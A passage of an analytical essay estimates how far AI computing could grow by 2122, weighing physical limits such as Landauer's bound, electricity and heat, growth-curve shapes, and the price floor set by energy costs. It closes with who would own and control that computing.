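Starting from the chips now in use gives a similar total. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 takes about 30 GW. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a little over 10 GW for chips with three quarters as much computing power. Most of the difference is probably overhead, since a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, according to Epoch AI.

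Drawing 30 GW and running at 40% of their rated speed, the chips do about 5×10¹¹ useful FLOP per joule. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) estimates that a language model uses 1.8 joules and on the order of 10¹² FLOP to generate one token, which implies nearly the same efficiency. Forethought's limit of 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule is 7.8 orders of magnitude higher. If AI took 30% of the electricity from solar panels on 5% of the world's land, it would have about 3.5 orders of magnitude more power than it needs now. Together, these gains would allow about 11.3 orders of magnitude more computation.

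*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that fundamental physical limits are too distant to stop AI from causing explosive economic growth this century. The table is consistent with this, because computing would grow a hundred-billion-fold before it reached the ceiling. But the table also implies that Landauer's limit, which is on the paper's list, could stop the growth of computing well before 2100.

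### Two paths to the same ceiling

Growth would slow before reaching a ceiling, and how early it slowed would greatly affect the level in 2122. Suppose computing is growing 1.53x a year in 2025 and the ceiling is 11 orders of magnitude above the 2025 level. On a logistic curve, computing reaches half the ceiling in 2085 and is practically at the ceiling by 2122. On a Gompertz curve, it is still four orders of magnitude below the ceiling in 2085. In 2122 it is at 1/140 of the ceiling and growing about 9% a year, and it doesn't reach half the ceiling until about 2239.

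If growth starts at the recent rate of 2.6x a year, the two curves are much closer together by 2122. The logistic curve reaches half the ceiling in 2052, and the Gompertz curve reaches it in about 2120. The shape of the curve therefore matters most if growth is already fairly slow.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) suggests a more general equation for growth that runs into a ceiling:

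d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*) − *f*(*A*)²/*K*

Here *f*(*A*) is how fast the quantity *A* would grow without a limit. If *f*(*A*) is proportional to *A*, this is the logistic equation. If *f*(*A*) rises more than proportionally with *A*, the equation describes a J-curve that eventually bends into an S-curve.

The same paper points out that the speed of growth can also have a limit. A maximum percentage rate would turn a J-curve into an ordinary exponential. The time solar panels take to generate the energy used to make them could set such a maximum. A limit on the amount added each year would instead make growth linear. Suppose the stock of computing grows 1.53x a year until 2060, after which factories can't add more computing in a year than they did in 2060. Even if no chip ever wore out, the stock would grow only about 22-fold from 2060 to 2122, compared with more than 11 orders of magnitude if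 exponential growth continued.

### Which assumptions matter most

The next table changes one assumption at a time, except where noted. The baseline is growth of 1.53x a year from 2025 that stops abruptly after 11 orders of magnitude.

| Assumption | Room, in orders of magnitude | Ceiling reached | Growth by 2122, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 11 | 2085 | 11 |
| Growth of 1.74x a year | 11 | 2071 | 11 |
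| Growth of 1.2x a year | 11 | 2164 | 7.7 |
| Chips stop improving at the CMOS limit | 7.3 | 2065 | 7.3 |
| AI gets 30% of present electricity and no more | 7.8 | 2067 | 7.8 |
| Both of these limits apply | 4.1 | 2047 | 4.1 |
| Reversible chips use a thousandth of the energy | 14 | 2101 | 14 |
| AI can use the Sun's whole output | 20 | 2133 | 17.9 |

The growth rate strongly affects when computing saturates, but above 1.3x it doesn't affect the amount of computing in 2122. The choice of ceiling changes that amount by almost 14 orders of magnitude. Most of this range comes from uncertainty about whether anything will replace today's transistors and whether computing will move into space, which the forecasters' growth rates don't help resolve.

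Litowitz and colleagues estimate a far larger gap, with AI using about 5×10¹⁹ times the thermodynamic minimum of energy. Most of this gap comes from the roughly 10¹² FLOP that each token takes, because they compare the energy for a whole token with the energy needed to erase 12 bits. Better software could close part of the gap by making each FLOP more useful, but it would not add any FLOP.

### How much power the forecast supercomputers would need

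Dividing the speeds that the Pros' comments imply for 2122 by 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, the limit for 8-bit numbers, gives the power they would need. Each FLOP takes about 5.5 times as much energy with the 64-bit numbers of the TOP500 test. The first row starts from LineShine's 2.198×10¹⁸ FLOP/s on TOP500 (2026)'s November list and assumes that the record keeps growing at its actual rate since 2022.

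| Forecast for 2122 | Speed (FLOP/s) | Power with 8-bit numbers | Power with 64-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth since 2022 continues (1.19x a year) | 4×10²⁵ | 1.3 megawatts | 7 megawatts |
| Pro's 25th percentile (1.3x) | 2.7×10²⁹ | 9 GW | 50 GW |
| Pro's median (1.53x) | 3.2×10³⁶ | 62% of the sunlight reaching Earth | 3.4 times that sunlight |
| Pro's 75th percentile, or the other Pro's base case | 10⁴² | about a ten-thousandth of the Sun's output | about a two-thousandth |
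| Median with 18 extra orders of magnitude | 3×10⁵⁴ | 280 million Suns | 1.6 billion Suns |

Only the first two forecasts could describe a conventional computer on Earth. The computer in the 25th-percentile forecast would need a fairly modest amount of power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its data centers to reach a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, which would be enough for the 8-bit version.

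But even this forecast assumes an enormous improvement in efficiency. ROMEO-2025, the second most energy-efficient supercomputer on TOP500's June 2026 ranking, does about 7×10¹⁰ FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the 25th-percentile machine would need 22 times the power of the sunlight reaching Earth. Efficiency would have to grow about 1.21x a year from that level to reach the 64-bit limit by 2122.

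The Pro's median fails by a wide margin. A single machine running at the 64-bit limit on all the electricity the world now generates would do about 2×10³¹ FLOP/s. The record would reach that speed in 2122 if it grew 1.36x a year from LineShine. Faster average growth requires more electricity than the world now produces, computers in space, or reversible computing.

The heat would be at least as serious a problem as the power supply. Nachtrieb and Smith define the "Kelvin limit" as the energy use at which waste heat would raise the Earth's surface to 100°C. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) quotes their finding that energy demand growing at 15% a year would reach that limit in 67 years. If only the electricity used by AI data centers grew at that rate, it would take about 114 years. The planet would become uninhabitable long before its surface got that hot. The Pro's median machine, running on 64-bit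 numbers, would give off more heat than the Kelvin limit allows.

Only a reversible computer could run at that speed on Earth, and to run on 50 GW it would have to use about 12 million times less energy than erasing the bits would take. Vaire hopes for a 4,000-fold improvement over today's chips, which use millions of times more energy than the minimum.

The forecast with 18 extra orders of magnitude is much harder to defend, because even a machine that used a billionth of the energy needed to erase information would need more than the Sun's entire output.

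### A floor under the price

Even if chips were free, someone would have to pay for the electricity. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 72 million joules. Multiplying by 3×10¹⁹ FLOP per joule gives the most computing a dollar could buy:

7.2×10⁷ × 3×10¹⁹ ≈ 2×10²⁷ FLOP per dollar

At this price, the electricity to train GPT-6 Astra would cost about 50 cents, compared with roughly $500 million for the training run at today's prices. Cotra's model starts from 4×10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025. If that figure grew 1.35x a year, it would reach the limit in about 2100.

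Changing the price of electricity has little effect on that date. The trend would reach the limit two years earlier at 8 cents, the upper end of the range Litowitz and colleagues give for American industry, and about eight years later at half a cent. The type of chip matters more. The date would be 2084 for conventional logic limited to 3×10¹⁷ FLOP per joule, and about 2068 at the CMOS limit.

The growth rate matters most. Price-performance would reach the limit in 2078 if it grew from the present 2×10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar at 1.49x a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023. At 1.2x a year from Cotra's starting point, it would take until 2148.

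Electricity could slow the fall in prices much sooner than any of these dates. At the present efficiency of 5×10¹¹ useful FLOP per joule, a dollar of electricity powers about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, so even if hardware were free, a dollar would buy only 19 times as much computing as it does now. If energy efficiency keeps doubling every 2.7 years, this limit will rise 29% a year, more slowly than price-performance, which would reach it in about 21 years, around 2047. From then on, computing could get cheaper only as fast as chips became more efficient or electricity became cheaper. In practice, the slowdown would be gradual, as electricity took up a larger share of the cost.

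This is a good reason to doubt that growth of 1.5x a year can continue for a century, even without assuming a particular ceiling. It also weakens the case for treating price-performance and energy as separate trends, as a simple extrapolation does.

### Combining supply and price

At the price floor, 5×10⁴⁰ FLOP would cost about $23 trillion a year in electricity. That is 18% of present world output, but would be about 1% of output in 2122 if the economy grows 3% a year. The world could then afford the full increase in computing of 11 orders of magnitude while spending roughly the same share of its income on computing as it does now. If the economy didn't grow at all, 1% of its output would buy about one-seventeenth as much computing.

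Very fast economic growth would also strain the energy supply. Metaculus reports that some forecasters' calculations put average production per person in 2122 at 78,000 times its present level. If the population stayed the same and people spent 1% of that income on electricity for computing at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, they would demand more power than Earth receives from sunlight, so the price would have to rise. Vast wealth, cheap energy and exponential growth in computing are therefore hard to combine on one planet.

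Scarcity could make computing more expensive again after decades of falling prices. Suppose supply stops growing in 2085 and spending keeps growing 3% a year with the economy. The price of a FLOP would then rise 3% a year and triple by 2122. The extra money would go to whoever owned the chips, the power stations or the land under the solar panels.

Cheaper computing might also bring this scarcity closer. Litowitz and colleagues compare AI to coal in Victorian England, where more efficient steam engines increased total coal use by making coal worth burning in more industries. They argue that each tenfold fall in the price of a token makes more than ten times as much use possible. If so, total spending rises as the price falls, and computing reaches the energy ceiling sooner.

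### What a dollar would mean

Metaculus reports that forecasters expected energy to be inexpensive in 2122 and most goods and services to cost close to nothing. Dollar prices would then be a poor measure of progress in computing. If chips were free and electricity became 1,000 times cheaper, a dollar would buy 1,000 times as many FLOP, even if computers were no more efficient. If all other prices fell by the same factor, a FLOP would cost the same as before relative to food or housing.

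FLOP per joule avoids this problem because a joule will be the same in 2122, but it doesn't measure what people have to give up to get the energy. The share of an average income needed to buy a given amount of computing is a better measure of that. Comparing prices across the century would probably require both measures.

Today's electricity prices, too, depend on policy as well as physics and technology. Litowitz and colleagues attribute low American industrial rates to a century of utility regulation and public investment, and think those rates are below the full cost to society. A government could change the price floor by changing its electricity tariffs.

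The price of using AI can fall much faster than the price of a FLOP. Between November 2021 and late 2024, the price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark fell from $60 to $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold drop. Price-performance growth of 1.5x a year would account for only about a 3.4-fold drop over that period. AI could therefore be far cheaper to use in 2122 even if the price of a FLOP had hardly changed for decades.

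The price in a single year can mislead. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would get cheaper over the next ten years, after inflation. All five did, and Ehrlich paid him $576.07. Litowitz and colleagues cite the investor Jeremy Grantham's observation that if the bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five. A shortage or glut in 2122 could similarly move the price of computing by a factor of two or three. That is tiny compared with the change over the whole century, but it could easily determine whether computing seemed to be getting scarcer or more plentiful at the time.

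### Who could use it

Total supply doesn't determine how much computing any one person, company or country can get. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But owners rent much of it to others. For example, xAI has agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data center to its competitor Anthropic, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Ownership still matters because the owner can raise the rent or choose another customer when the contract ends.

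Computing is also becoming more concentrated at single sites. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. The largest is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 3% of the world's total if the stock has grown 2.6x since the end of 2025. If both trends continued, one site would hold all the world's AI computing in about 15 years, so the record will have to grow more slowly before then.

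Differences between countries are also large. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. If the site grew 2.6x a year, it would reach Colossus 2's current capacity in less than three years. But if both sites grew at the same rate, Huawei's would still have 7% of Colossus 2's capacity in 2122.

Whether such gaps would matter depends on what people want computing for. Shared equally among nine billion people, 5×10⁴⁰ FLOP a year would give each person about ten times as much as all the world's AI chips do now. If a few owners instead kept all but a millionth of it, everyone else would still get an average of about 6×10²⁴ FLOP a year, more than a quarter of what it took to train GPT-4. That would probably be plenty for medical advice or education, but it would be of little use to a company or government competing with the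 owners, who would have a million times as much.
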